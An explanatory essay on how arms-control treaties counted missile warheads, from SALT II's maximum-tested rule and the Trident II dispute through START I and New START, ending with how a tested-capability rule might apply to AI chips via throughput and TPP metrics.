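Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, opposed rating missiles by their tests. In October 1987, during a dispute over Trident II tests, he called the SALT II rule "silly" and "contrary to fact", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Tests Could Complicate Arms Talks*. He said many missiles carry fewer warheads than they did in tests because a lighter load gives them longer range and often better accuracy. He wanted treaties to count the warheads actually on each missile.

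Weinberger was right about the facts. The Poseidon had flown with fourteen reentry vehicles but reportedly carried nine or ten. Lowenthal calculates that the 320 missiles in service held between 2,880 and 3,200 warheads, while a count at the tested maximum would have given 4,480. The lighter load also increased the missile's range, which let a submarine patrol a larger area of ocean and made it harder to find.

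Under a limit on total warheads, counting a missile at its tested maximum can also encourage its owner to load it fully. If a missile counts as fourteen warheads, carrying only nine leaves no more room under the limit. Lowenthal expected the rule to give both sides this incentive.

Weinberger's proposal was close to the Soviet delegation's 1975 proposal to count only launchers that actually contained MIRVed missiles. By 1987, Soviet negotiators instead wanted to count each new missile at its tested maximum.

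A missile's actual load is hard to verify. Scoville told the Senate in 1970 that an owner could replace one large warhead with several smaller ones without changing the outside of the missile. He doubted that either government would allow the close, short-notice inspections needed to check. Lowenthal was hardly more optimistic in 1982, and added that even a successful inspection would settle little unless inspectors covered the whole force and did so repeatedly.

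Under later treaties, inspectors counted warheads, which made Weinberger's idea more practical than it had been in the 1970s. Without inspectors, each side would have had to rely on the loads the other declared, and either could have lowered its count by declaring fewer warheads than it carried. The maximum-tested rule overstated many forces, but both sides could apply it with the radars and satellites they already had.

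SALT II relied on a declared load in one case, the American promise to keep only three warheads on each Minuteman III. Lowenthal thought such a promise would be very hard to accept under the deeper cuts Reagan proposed in 1982, which would have limited each side to 2,500 warheads on land-based missiles. Loading 100 Minuteman IIIs with seven warheads instead of three would have added 400 warheads, or 16 percent of that limit.

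## How did the rule affect missile testing?

Because SALT II didn't limit total warheads, a high test result had no downside for a country and could allow it to deploy a bigger load. In the START talks of the 1980s, negotiators aimed to limit total warheads, and under such a limit a high test result would use up more of a country's allowance. A government that expected START to copy SALT II's counting rule therefore had a reason to hold back in its tests, even before there was a treaty. The United States faced this problem in 1987 with the Trident II.

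### The plan to test twelve warheads

The Navy wanted two versions of the missile for two kinds of target. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the eight-warhead version carried the Mark-5 reentry vehicle, with a yield of about 475 kilotons, for use against the newest Soviet silos and deeply buried command centres. The twelve-warhead version carried the 100-kiloton Mark-4, for use against the far more numerous targets that were less protected, such as older silos and munitions bunkers. The twelve-warhead version was also cheap, because the Navy could reuse Mark-4s from the older Trident I. An adapter ring on the post-boost vehicle provided the twelve stations, or mounting places.

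The Navy planned 30 development flights and had made seven by November 1987. Only the sixth, in September, flew the twelve-warhead version, and it used ten of the twelve stations. The eighth flight was supposed to be the first to use all twelve.

The State Department opposed testing more than eight warheads, and the Navy reportedly did too. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Navy feared that a count of twelve per missile would leave it with up to a third fewer submarines than it wanted. Weinberger, the defense secretary, overrode both, and in August the White House approved the September flight and the full one to follow. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, accused Weinberger of wanting to "throw sand in the works" of the arms talks. Other critics asked why the tests had to come so early, since the Navy didn't plan to deploy the twelve-warhead version until after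 1993.

The Los Angeles Times editorial *Call It Off* opposed the test because, after one flight with twelve warheads, the Soviet Union could justifiably count every new Trident missile as carrying twelve. If the United States then decided to load them that way, four extra warheads on each of 24 missiles in each of 20 submarines would add 1,920 warheads to an arsenal that both governments were trying to halve.

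Weinberger denied trying to obstruct the talks. He said he wanted to test the missile at its designed capacity to make sure it worked, as with any weapon, and he saw no reason to let the counting rule of an unratified treaty interfere. The Navy's engineers also had their own reason for testing early. The missile was already entering production, so the sooner a test flight revealed a fault in either version, the fewer finished missiles the Navy would have to modify.

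### How many warheads had flown?

Press reports from 1987 give conflicting warhead counts for the Trident 2 tests. In October the Los Angeles Times reported that the September flight had carried nine warheads and a test guidance package, the equivalent of ten warheads, and that the full test would carry eleven and a package. In December the same newspaper's *U.S. Postpones Trident 2 Test, Avoids Controversy* stated that the missile had never flown with more than eight.

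The December figure is almost certainly wrong. The Congressional Budget Office says the sixth flight carried nine Mark-4 reentry vehicles and an electronics pod. *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 1988 yearbook, lists the same load and dates the flight to 8 September. It also lists a flight on 6 October with eight Mark-5s. The Mark-5 version could carry at most eight, so the December reporter may have confused the two versions.

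SALT II's method wouldn't have given this flight an obvious rating. The missile carried nine reentry vehicles, but SALT II's limit on release procedures also counted those that released nothing. If the post-boost vehicle performed a full release procedure for the station that held the electronics, the total was ten.

### Three ways to handle the rating

The Congressional Budget Office published its study in November 1987, a few weeks before the expected test of all twelve stations. It assumed that START would allow each side 4,800 ballistic missile warheads, as the United States was then proposing, and compared three options.

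The United States could continue the tests but insist on counting the missile as eight warheads, promising to cancel the twelve-warhead version if the two sides reached an agreement. This would preserve the test programme and allow a large submarine fleet. The Soviet Union would almost certainly object that a missile fully tested with twelve warheads should count as twelve. Inspectors could confirm that a missile held eight, but the United States could still leave the treaty and load four more. The American position would also be awkward because some Soviet missiles might carry more warheads than they had released in tests, so American negotiators could end up arguing that test counts were too high for their own missile but too low for Soviet ones.

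The second option was to continue the tests and accept a count of twelve. The Soviet Union would have little to complain about, but in the study's example the Navy would have room for only 12 Trident submarines instead of 18.

The United States had 36 missile submarines in 1987. If it had only twelve, split between two oceans, perhaps three to five would be at sea in each ocean, because one to three would be in port on each coast. The Soviet Union might then find it worthwhile to put much more effort into trailing or sabotaging them. The Navy could spread its warheads over more submarines by filling some launch tubes with concrete. It could also cut a section out of each submarine or design a smaller one, but both would be expensive.

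The third option was to cancel all further tests of the twelve-warhead version and claim a count of eight. This would delay development by a few months at most. The Navy could change its mind as late as 1990 and still deploy on schedule. If it wanted smaller warheads on some missiles, it could develop a post-boost vehicle that held only eight Mark-4s.

The third option would work only if the Soviet Union believed that one or two flights had not proved the twelve-warhead design. The study gave reasons on both sides. The Navy might need few flights because it had long experience with submarine missiles and good computer models. But the flights used development missiles that would differ from the production ones, came six or seven years before deployment, and gave engineers no chance to study the results, change the design and fly it again. The Congressional Budget Office didn't try to settle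 the question, but it warned that each additional test would weaken the American argument.

A footnote describes the problems with counting each version at the number of warheads it actually carried. The Soviet Union would have had trouble checking how many of each version the United States had deployed, and the United States could have converted one version into the other. The United States also did not want to set a precedent for counting some SS-18s as single-warhead missiles when others carried ten.

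### Phantom warheads

If every Trident II missile counted as twelve warheads, each one that carried eight would be charged with four warheads it didn't have. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the effect using two sample forces that it thought covered the plausible range.

| | Smaller submarine share | Larger submarine share |
|---|---|---|
| Trident IIs carrying twelve | 108 | 78 |
| Trident IIs carrying eight | 108 | 234 |
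| Warheads counted, all missiles | 4,798 | 4,798 |
| Warheads carried, all missiles | 4,366 | 3,862 |
| Phantom warheads | 432 | 936 |

The first force has 108 × 4 = 432 phantom warheads, or 9 percent of the warheads counted. The second has 234 × 4 = 936, or almost 20 percent.

The analysts then compared each force with an identical one in which real Mark-5 warheads replaced the phantoms. Against 5,000 very hard targets, the most demanding set in the study, the share of targets destroyed was at most four percentage points lower for the first force than for its counterpart, and at most twelve points lower for the second. After a Soviet first strike, the difference never exceeded ten points. It was smaller against shorter target lists, because the United States had warheads to spare.

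The second force usually did better than the first against 5,000 targets after a Soviet strike, even though it had more than twice as many phantoms, because it had more of its real warheads at sea. In the model, the strike destroyed every missile in a silo but only 30 percent of those on submarines.

The study therefore predicted that the phantom warheads would cause more political than military trouble. The Senate would have had to accept a treaty that set equal limits but might have left the Soviet Union with several hundred more real warheads. The United States could have avoided the phantoms by deploying only the twelve-warhead version, but it would have lost the larger warheads it wanted for the hardest targets.

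### Testing twelve stations with eight warheads

Congress could also have tried a compromise that let the Navy keep testing the twelve-station version, but never with more than eight warheads aboard. Officially, no Trident II would have flown with more than eight after the ban, and the test programme would have continued almost unchanged.

The Congressional Budget Office thought this would fail because the Navy could use different stations on different flights. Two flights with eight reentry vehicles each could use all twelve stations, and the Navy had 23 development flights left. Over those flights, engineers could find and correct faults, then test the corrections on missiles that increasingly resembled the production model. With computer modelling to cover what the flights didn't test, they could probably trust the missile with twelve warheads without flying twelve together.

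SALT II's limit on release procedures would not have prevented this either. It would have stopped a missile with eight warheads from practising four more releases on the same flight, but it would have allowed the missile to release all eight from any of its stations. The study suggested that Congress consider banning tests of any post-boost vehicle designed for more than eight warheads, regardless of how many it carried in a given test.

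The compromise also created a diplomatic problem. The United States had been urging the Soviet Union to test its missiles at full capability so that American analysts could see what the missiles could do. If the Navy repeatedly flew a twelve-station missile with eight warheads, the Soviet Union could accuse the Navy of deliberately undertesting. The charge would have been hard to answer, because a test record is useful for rating a missile only if the owner tests the missile's full capability.

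### The summit settles on eight

The test of all twelve stations did not take place in 1987. SIPRI attributes this to the test's implications for a START agreement and for the size of the submarine fleet. The eighth flight was due on 10 December, the last day of Reagan's Washington summit with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The Navy postponed it, citing technical reasons, though administration officials conceded that they didn't want to launch the missile while Gorbachev was in Washington. They also said it would not carry twelve warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Trident Test Is 'Flawless'* reports that the missile flew on 11 December with an undisclosed number of dummy warheads.

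At the summit, the Soviet negotiators proposed that flight tests should determine the warhead count for existing missiles. The Americans wanted to list an agreed number for each type and check it by inspection. Under the American proposal, a Soviet inspector could pick any launch tube on a submarine and see how many warheads its missile carried.

According to the State Department record of the talks, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, liked the inspections but objected to letting a side test more warheads than it declared. If relations worsened, he said, that side could quickly add the extra warheads. If it meant to deploy a missile with ten, he asked, "why test it at 12 or 14?" Admiral Howe replied that the United States wanted to be free to modernize its missiles and test them with larger loads if necessary, and that it would declare a higher number if it ever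 deployed one.

The joint statement of 10 December, published by the Reagan Library (1987), listed agreed warhead numbers, including eight for the Trident II. It counted the Minuteman III, which had flown with seven warheads, at three, and the Poseidon, which had flown with fourteen, at ten. The four Soviet types from SALT II's table kept their tested maximums, so among these older missiles, the move away from test results benefited only the United States. Among newer missiles, the statement counted the Soviet SS-N-23 at four, while a Pentagon publication that year had reported ten.

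Cancelling the full test may have helped the United States get a rating of eight warheads, but it is hard to say how much. Once it had a promise of inspections, the Soviet Union accepted a rating of eight for a missile that had flown with nine, and accepted ratings much further below the tested number for the Minuteman III and the Poseidon. It might have accepted eight even after a flight with twelve, perhaps in return for a concession elsewhere. The case does show that a counting rule can change a test programme before anyone has agreed to it. SALT II had lapsed and the United States had not accepted SALT II's counting rule for START, yet officials argued over a single flight because of the rating it might produce.

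The two sides had not agreed on whether a country could test a missile above its listed number. START I, signed in 1991, settled this largely in Akhromeyev's favour. It banned flight tests with more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to the missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty documents.

The Navy's supporters worried about its fleet even at eight warheads per missile. A letter answering an October 1989 article, the Naval Submarine League's *Trident Warheads*, assumed that the United States would keep 2,250 warheads on land under a limit of 4,900. The remaining 2,650 would fill 13 Trident submarines at eight warheads per missile, but only nine at twelve.

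The Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) repeated the promise that the missile carried no more than eight reentry vehicles, and introduced a new measurement to address doubts about the cover that hid them during inspections. Inspectors would watch base staff measure the gap between the top of the cover and the top of the missile's third-stage motor. A result within three centimetres of an agreed benchmark counted as indirect confirmation.

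### Did the SS-18 practise fourteen releases?

The Soviet Union faced similar accusations over the SS-18. The reports go back at least to November 1980, when Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* stated that the missile "has been tested for the release of fourteen warheads".

The evidence is thin. The sentence appears in a column about Soviet conduct that relies heavily on Robin Beard, a Republican congressman, and on unnamed congressional sources, but the column gives no source for this claim. It also gives no date or number of flights, and it is unclear whether the missile released fourteen objects or only performed the manoeuvres. The two governments had agreed in 1979 that no SS-18 had flown with more than ten reentry vehicles, which makes practice releases more likely. Akhromeyev told the Americans in 1987 that the Soviet Union had tested the missile at ten and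 deployed it at ten. If he meant reentry vehicles, his statement is consistent with fourteen practice releases.

The date matters because SALT II's limit on release procedures applied only after 1 May 1979. A flight after that date would have broken a limit that both governments said they would respect. An earlier flight would have broken no limit and left the missile's listed number unchanged. The claim is plausible but not established.

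### The INF Treaty and the RS-26

At the same Washington summit, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Intercontinental missiles, which have longer ranges, remained legal. The treaty listed the existing missiles it covered. For any other ballistic missile, Article VII defined the range as the maximum distance to which its owner had tested it. For cruise missiles, it used the distance they could fly in their standard design before running out of fuel.

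This definition gave the owner of a ballistic missile near the ban's upper range limit an incentive to test it at a longer range. One flight beyond 5,500 kilometres could take the missile out of the ban, even if the owner mainly wanted it for nearer targets.

Many American critics suspected Russia of doing this with the RS-26 Rubezh, which appears to use the first two stages of a larger intercontinental missile. Its first test, in September 2011, failed after eight kilometres. In May 2012 it flew 5,800 kilometres with a single light warhead, according to *RS-26 Rubezh*, a page by the Washington think tank CSIS, so it counted as an ICBM under New START. Later flights covered only about 2,000 kilometres. The first of these, in October 2012, carried a heavier payload.

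The May flight exceeded the 5,500-kilometre boundary by about 300 kilometres, or 5 percent. Missiles fly farther with lighter payloads, so the RS-26 might not have reached 5,500 kilometres with a heavier one, but the INF definition did not specify a payload. If the May flight had failed too, the missile's longest test would have been about 2,000 kilometres, well inside the banned range.

In a study, NSRI, a defence research institute at the University of Nebraska, puts the long flight at 5,700 kilometres and presumes that Russia made it to qualify the missile as an ICBM. The short flights were between two sites far inland, and NSRI offers another explanation for them, which is that foreign governments had more trouble collecting intelligence there. An intercontinental missile tested over a short distance may still be able to fly farther.

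Russia maintained that the missile's range exceeded 5,500 kilometres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington* reports that Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said the same. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Russia Again Flight Tests New ICBM to Treaty-Violating Range*, an unnamed American official asked why Russia kept testing the missile at intermediate ranges but "gets to call it an ICBM". The State Department's annual compliance report, which accused Russia of violating the treaty with a different missile, didn't address the question.

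Russia seems to have had the better legal argument, since the INF Treaty based the classification only on how far the missile had flown. Any deployed RS-26 would have counted toward New START's limits, but the classification gave Russia a legal way to field a missile that could threaten Europe at ranges the INF Treaty was supposed to ban. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 over a different missile. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and the Pentagon described it as based on the RS-26. That makes the critics' suspicion more plausible, though it doesn't prove what Russia intended in 2012.

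### Four responses to a rating based on tests

The owners in these cases had four distinct ways to influence a rating through their choice of tests:

- Test less. The owner never flies the larger load and keeps the lower rating, as the United States did when it dropped the test of all twelve Trident II stations. Arms controllers generally want this response, provided that the owner really does lose confidence in the larger load.
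- Test in parts. The owner spreads the larger capability over several flights or practises releases without warheads. Counting release procedures catches the extra practice on a single flight, but only a limit on the equipment itself catches a missile that uses different stations each time.
- Test early. The owner flies the full load before a cut-off date or before the parties settle on a rule. This pays if the treaty turns past tests into permissions, as SALT II did for land-based missiles, or ignores them when it counts. If the treaty charges for past tests, the owner may regret them.
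- Test high to change category. The owner makes one demanding flight to move the weapon out of a banned class, as Russia may have done with the RS-26. A treaty can make this harder by specifying the payload for the test or by requiring more than one such flight.

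## How did later treaties change the rule?

George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Unlike SALT II, it limited total warheads, allowing each side 6,000, of which at most 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. Under the treaty's counting rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271. START I kept SALT II's practice of rating missiles by type but relied less on test results. New START dropped ratings by type in 2010 and counted the warheads actually on each missile.

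### Attributed numbers

Article III(4) of the *START Treaty* (U.S. State Department) sets an attributed number of warheads for each type of missile. Every deployed missile of that type adds this number to its owner's total, however many warheads it actually carries.

For missile types that already existed in 1991, the negotiators listed the warhead numbers in a data annex. Almost all came from the joint statement of December 1987, so the Trident II stayed at eight and the Minuteman III at three. Later tests could not raise these numbers, because START I banned flying a missile with more reentry vehicles than its attributed number. The negotiators made an exception for the old Soviet SS-11. Some SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles, but the missile could not aim them separately, so it counted as one warhead.

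Under START I, the number attributed to a new type was the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in a flight test, up to ten. START I also counted practice releases, which SALT II's table of tested maxima had left out. If a new missile released four reentry vehicles and then performed two more release procedures without releasing anything, the test counted as six. As before, releasing decoys did not count if the procedure differed from the one used for reentry vehicles.

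Tests also became easier to observe. *START* (1991), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the treaty, reports that the treaty banned encrypting or jamming telemetry, with limited exceptions. After every flight, the missile's owner had to hand over the telemetry tapes and data on the missile's acceleration.

Owners could not load a missile with more warheads than the number attributed to it, but bombers could carry more than their number. Each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry twenty, and each Soviet one counted as eight but could carry sixteen. This discount applied to 150 American bombers and 180 Soviet ones, which left room for 1,500 uncounted American cruise missiles and 1,440 Soviet ones. The two governments had negotiated these numbers rather than measuring what a bomber could do.

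### The 40 percent rule

Under a rating based only on tests, a government could design a missile for eight warheads, fly it with three and keep the other five for a crisis. The US government's commentary on the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, calls this "under-demonstrating". START I dealt with it by setting a minimum:

minimum = 0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle flown on that type, rounded down

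The attributed number was the tested maximum or this minimum, whichever was larger.

According to the commentary, reentry vehicles make up about half of the throw-weight on modern missiles, and fuel, guidance and the dispensing mechanism account for most of the rest. Some Soviet designs were less efficient, so the Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent to ensure the formula never credited a missile with more warheads than it could carry.

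A hypothetical missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms, and its lightest tested reentry vehicle weighs 150 kilograms. The formula gives 0.4 × 2,000 ÷ 150 = 5.33, so the missile counts as at least five warheads even if its owner has tested it with only three. If the owner has tested it with seven, it counts as seven.

Owners could still benefit from undertesting despite the minimum. If this missile can use half its throw-weight for reentry vehicles, it can lift six, one more than the minimum, so its owner could leave one uncounted. The owner could also lower the minimum by testing the missile only with heavy reentry vehicles. If each weighed 250 kilograms, the formula would give 3.2, and the minimum would fall to three. But to take advantage of that later, the owner would have to rely on lighter reentry vehicles that the missile had never carried in a test.

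The rule covered two groups of new missiles:

- new types with one reentry vehicle
- new types with several reentry vehicles and a front section of an existing design, whether or not the missile could aim them separately

The front section is the part of the missile that holds the reentry vehicles and the equipment for releasing them. A new type of missile with several reentry vehicles and a "fundamentally new" front section was exempt from the minimum unless both sides agreed otherwise in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which handled questions about the treaty. Until they agreed, the tested maximum alone set the number. An owner might therefore have avoided the minimum by designing an unusual front section and then refusing to agree. START I limited this risk by allowing each side only two such types.

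The formula counted a single-warhead missile as at least two warheads if its reentry vehicle weighed less than a fifth of the throw-weight. SALT II had been stricter with single-warhead missiles that had a targeting device, requiring the reentry vehicle to weigh at least half the throw-weight.

The 40 percent rule combined a test record with an engineering estimate, and a rule for chips could do the same. The missile rule needed a reliable figure for throw-weight, which the parties settled at the missile's eighth flight test. Exchanging telemetry would have helped each side check the other's figure.

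### Lowering a missile's number

A country that wanted to carry fewer warheads on an existing missile could sometimes get the number attributed to that missile reduced, which arms controllers call downloading. The count then no longer included warheads the missile didn't carry, but the country might later put the removed warheads back. START I therefore allowed downloading only under strict conditions.

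Each side could claim reductions of up to 1,250 warheads at any one time. The United States could take them from the Minuteman III and two other types, and the Soviet Union from the SS-N-18 submarine missile and two other types. On each side, the two other types together could account for at most 500 of the 1,250. The Soviet Union could not claim reductions on its heavy missiles, such as the SS-18.

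The SS-N-18 missile counted as seven warheads in 1987. In late 1990 the Soviet Union announced that every SS-N-18 now carried three and that it had destroyed the equipment for carrying seven. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, confirmed this in a letter to the American secretary of state, James Baker. The negotiators agreed to count each missile as three warheads, but they counted the reduction of four per missile toward the limit of 1,250. That used up 896, which implies 224 missiles, and left 354 for the other Soviet types. On the American side, cutting 500 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one would have used up 1,000.

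The official commentary explains how the conditions worked but does not name a breakout risk for each. The likely reasons are as follows:

- The limit of 1,250 capped the number of warheads that a side could quickly restore. Adding that many to the permitted 4,900 would have increased a missile force by about a quarter.
- An owner could remove at most four warheads from each missile. Without this limit, it could have declared a ten-warhead missile to be a single-warhead one and kept nine empty places ready.
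- If an owner removed more than two warheads from each missile, it had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and install a new one. For the Minuteman III, any reduction required this. The owner would then have needed new equipment before it could reload the missile.
- Owners could not download new types at all. Otherwise, an owner could have tested a new missile with ten warheads, claimed a count of six and kept a proven larger load in reserve.
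- If an owner downloaded an existing type of ICBM to six warheads, no new type of ICBM could count as more than six. A matching rule covered submarine missiles, but neither rule applied to reductions on the Minuteman III or the SS-N-18. This prevented an owner from downloading old missiles to make room for new ten-warhead ones, then reloading the old ones in a crisis.
- ICBMs of the same type with different attributed numbers could not share a base, and submarines carrying such missiles could not share an ocean. This avoided a repeat of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where identical silos held missiles with different loads.

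The platform condition was weak. START I did not define a platform, so each owner decided what to destroy, and the treaty provided no way to verify the destruction. An owner that removed only one or two warheads from a missile other than the Minuteman III could keep the old platform with its empty places. Inspectors could check that a missile held no more than its new number of warheads on the day they saw it, but they could not tell how fast the owner could put warheads back.

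START II, signed in 1993, would also have let the two sides make some of their cuts by downloading, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but it never took effect.

### Checking the Trident II

START I inspectors had to confirm that a missile held no more reentry vehicles than its attributed number. For the Trident II, a cover measurement supplemented the usual inspection. The United States first demonstrated this measurement at the Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia on 7–9 February 2005. That November, it promised to carry no more than eight reentry vehicles on each Trident II for the rest of the treaty's term.

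According to the Department of Defense statement, the inspectors first looked at the covered front section for 15 minutes. Two pairs of inspectors then each watched a measurement of the gap between the cover and the third-stage motor. The expected gap was 23 centimetres for one configuration of the missile and 24 for the other, and the inspectors averaged the two results if both were close enough. In their report, they put an asterisk in place of a warhead count, with a note explaining the indirect confirmation.

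The measurement showed only that the cover sat in the same position as at the demonstration. Presumably, the cover would not have sat that way on a missile with more than eight reentry vehicles. Russia held its own demonstration for the SS-25, a single-warhead missile, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007).

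These procedures did not show how many warheads a Trident II carried if it had fewer than the maximum. The Navy was already removing some warheads in 2005 to meet another treaty's limits, but every missile still counted as eight warheads under START I.

### Counting actual loads

START I expired in December 2009. New START, signed in April 2010, stopped attributing a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016), that total included the actual number of warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber. This counting method was close to what Weinberger had wanted in 1987.

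If the United States deployed 240 Trident IIs with four warheads each, START I would count 240 × 8 = 1,920 warheads, 960 more than the missiles carried. New START would count only the 960 on board. But if each missile had room for eight, the United States could add another 960 after leaving the treaty, and only START I counted that spare capacity.

Under New START, the Navy could spread its warheads over more submarines without the empty places on its missiles counting toward the limit, which would have solved its problem in the Trident II dispute. An owner could also change its missiles' loads without using up a downloading allowance or replacing platforms. Testing a missile with more warheads no longer raised the number counted for it, so the treaty gave owners no reason to test missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry.

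Critics saw some of this freedom as a weakness. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* complained that New START dropped START I's limits on how many warheads a missile could carry. The Deep Cuts Commission's *After New START* points out that the treaty did not limit warheads in storage, so either side could legally keep a supply for reloading its missiles. The treaty's count was also inaccurate for bombers, because it counted each one as a single warhead however many it could carry.

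Counting actual loads also made the treaty depend on inspections. Before the pandemic, the two sides conducted eighteen a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. If inspectors opened ten missiles a year, chosen at random from a large force in which one missile in ten secretly carried extra warheads, they would have about a 65 percent chance of finding a violation within a year, because the chance that all ten would look correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If only one missile in a hundred did, the chance of finding a violation would fall to about 10 percent. Inspections like these are fairly good at detecting cheating large enough to alter the strategic balance, but poor at detecting a small excess.

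### After the inspections stopped

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, as the Russian International Affairs Council notes. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the State Department could not confirm in its last three annual reports that Russia had kept to the warhead limit, although the United States detected no breakout. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the 2024 report, in which the department judged that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of that year and may have exceeded it slightly. In the same report, the department expressed high confidence that there was no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's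 *New START on the Brink*. Without inspections, American intelligence could apparently rule out a large violation but not a small one.

A rule based on attributed numbers would have been less affected when inspections stopped, because each side could still have counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite and multiplied by the agreed numbers. That would have given the treaty's official total, though neither side could have been sure the other's missiles carried no more than their attributed numbers.

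New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Putin had offered to keep its numerical limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States did not accept the offer. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would observe the limits as long as it saw the United States doing the same, according to the Associated Press' *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (2026). Antiwar.com reported that month in *State Department Official* that a State Department official denied the two countries had a "gentlemen's agreement" to observe the limits.

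Either country may now load extra warheads onto its existing missiles. In October, Balzer (2026) argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the United States would be right to do so. Talks on a replacement treaty had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they were overdue (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

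On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that their statement gave no time frame and did not mention negotiations on a three-way treaty to reduce nuclear arms. China has consistently rejected such a treaty because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts first.

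## What would count as a chip's tested capability?

A missile's flight test gives a whole number of warheads, and any dispute is over one or two at most. A speed test on a chip gives a different number for each numerical format, clock speed and set of input data, so the parties would have to agree on which result counts. None of the rules and drafts described below rates chips by their test record, the way SALT II rated missiles. Applying the SALT II rule to AI chips is therefore an extrapolation, and anyone drafting such a rule would first need to define "tested".

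### Design, data sheet or measurement

An agreement that rated chips at their highest demonstrated throughput could use the peak computed from the design, the highest figure the maker has published, or the highest figure anyone has measured. These three figures differ even for a chip as well known as Nvidia's H100.

The server version of the H100 has 132 active processor blocks, which together do 270,336 16-bit multiply-accumulates per clock tick. Counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, that gives 989 trillion operations per second at 1.83 billion ticks per second, which matches Nvidia's published figure. But Nvidia's figure for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip implies a clock of 1.98 billion ticks per second. If the 16-bit circuits ran at that speed too, their peak would be 1,070 trillion, 8 percent higher. The full design has 144 blocks, but Nvidia disables 12 so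 it can sell chips with small manufacturing defects. With all 144 working at the faster clock, the peak would be about 1,168 trillion.

Rating a chip by its design peak protects best against breakout. To calculate that peak, a rival needs to know how many arithmetic units the chip has and how fast they can run, which the maker may keep secret. The rating can also count more capability against the owner than the chip can deliver, because running every unit at the fastest clock speed may exceed the chip's power limit.

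Published figures are easy to collect. Companies that sell chips want impressive numbers, so their data sheets are unlikely to understate speed by much as long as a high figure has no downside for them. A state that designs chips for its own use doesn't need to attract buyers and could publish a low figure or none.

A measured maximum is closest to what SALT II used. It would catch a chip that runs faster than its data sheet claims, but not speed that nobody has measured. It also raises the question of whose tests count, because anyone who buys or rents an H100 can test it, whereas only the Soviet Union could fly an SS-19. If every measurement counted, a hobbyist in a third country could raise the rating of every H100. The parties would probably want to accept only results they could reproduce.

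They would also have to define what counts as one type of chip. Nvidia sells an H100 card with fewer active blocks and a lower power limit than the server version, and publishes a 16-bit speed of about 756 trillion operations per second for it. If the two versions were one type, each card would count at the server version's 989 trillion, 31 percent above the card's own published speed.

### Total processing performance

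The simplest rating would be the largest number of operations per second in any format. This would give very high ratings to chips that can work with very short numbers. Nvidia's published dense speeds for the A100, the chip before the H100, show the problem:

| Bits per number | Trillion operations per second | Operations × bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 312 | 4,992 |
| 8 | 624 | 4,992 |
| 4 | 1,248 | 4,992 |
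| 1 | 4,992 | 4,992 |

Rating chips by their raw maximum speed would give the A100 a score of 4,992 because of 1-bit circuits that few neural networks can use. An otherwise identical chip whose shortest format was eight bits would score 624, an eighth as much. Multiplying each speed by the number of bits in its format gives both chips the same score.

US export controls make this correction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the office in the Commerce Department that writes the controls, defines a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as:

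TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, with each multiply-accumulate counted as two operations. The H100 peaks at about 494.5 trillion per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Its published 8-bit speed gives the same result apart from rounding.

If a chip has a different TPP at different bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest. In this respect TPP already works like a maximum-tested rule. But for a chip that can process both sparse and dense matrices, the exporter uses the dense figure.

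The definition relies on manufacturers' claims and doesn't require anyone to measure a chip's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to calculate the highest rate theoretically possible, then assumes that this is "the highest value the manufacturer claims" in its product literature. For the H100, however, the two figures differ by at least 8 percent if the theoretical rate is calculated at the faster clock speed.

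Two counting rules could matter for unusual chips. An exporter adds up the TPP of all the processing units on a chip, apparently even if the chip could not power them all at full speed together. When a chip multiplies numbers of different lengths, the exporter uses the bit length of the longer one. A chip that did 1,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit weights and 16-bit inputs would therefore have a TPP of 16,000.

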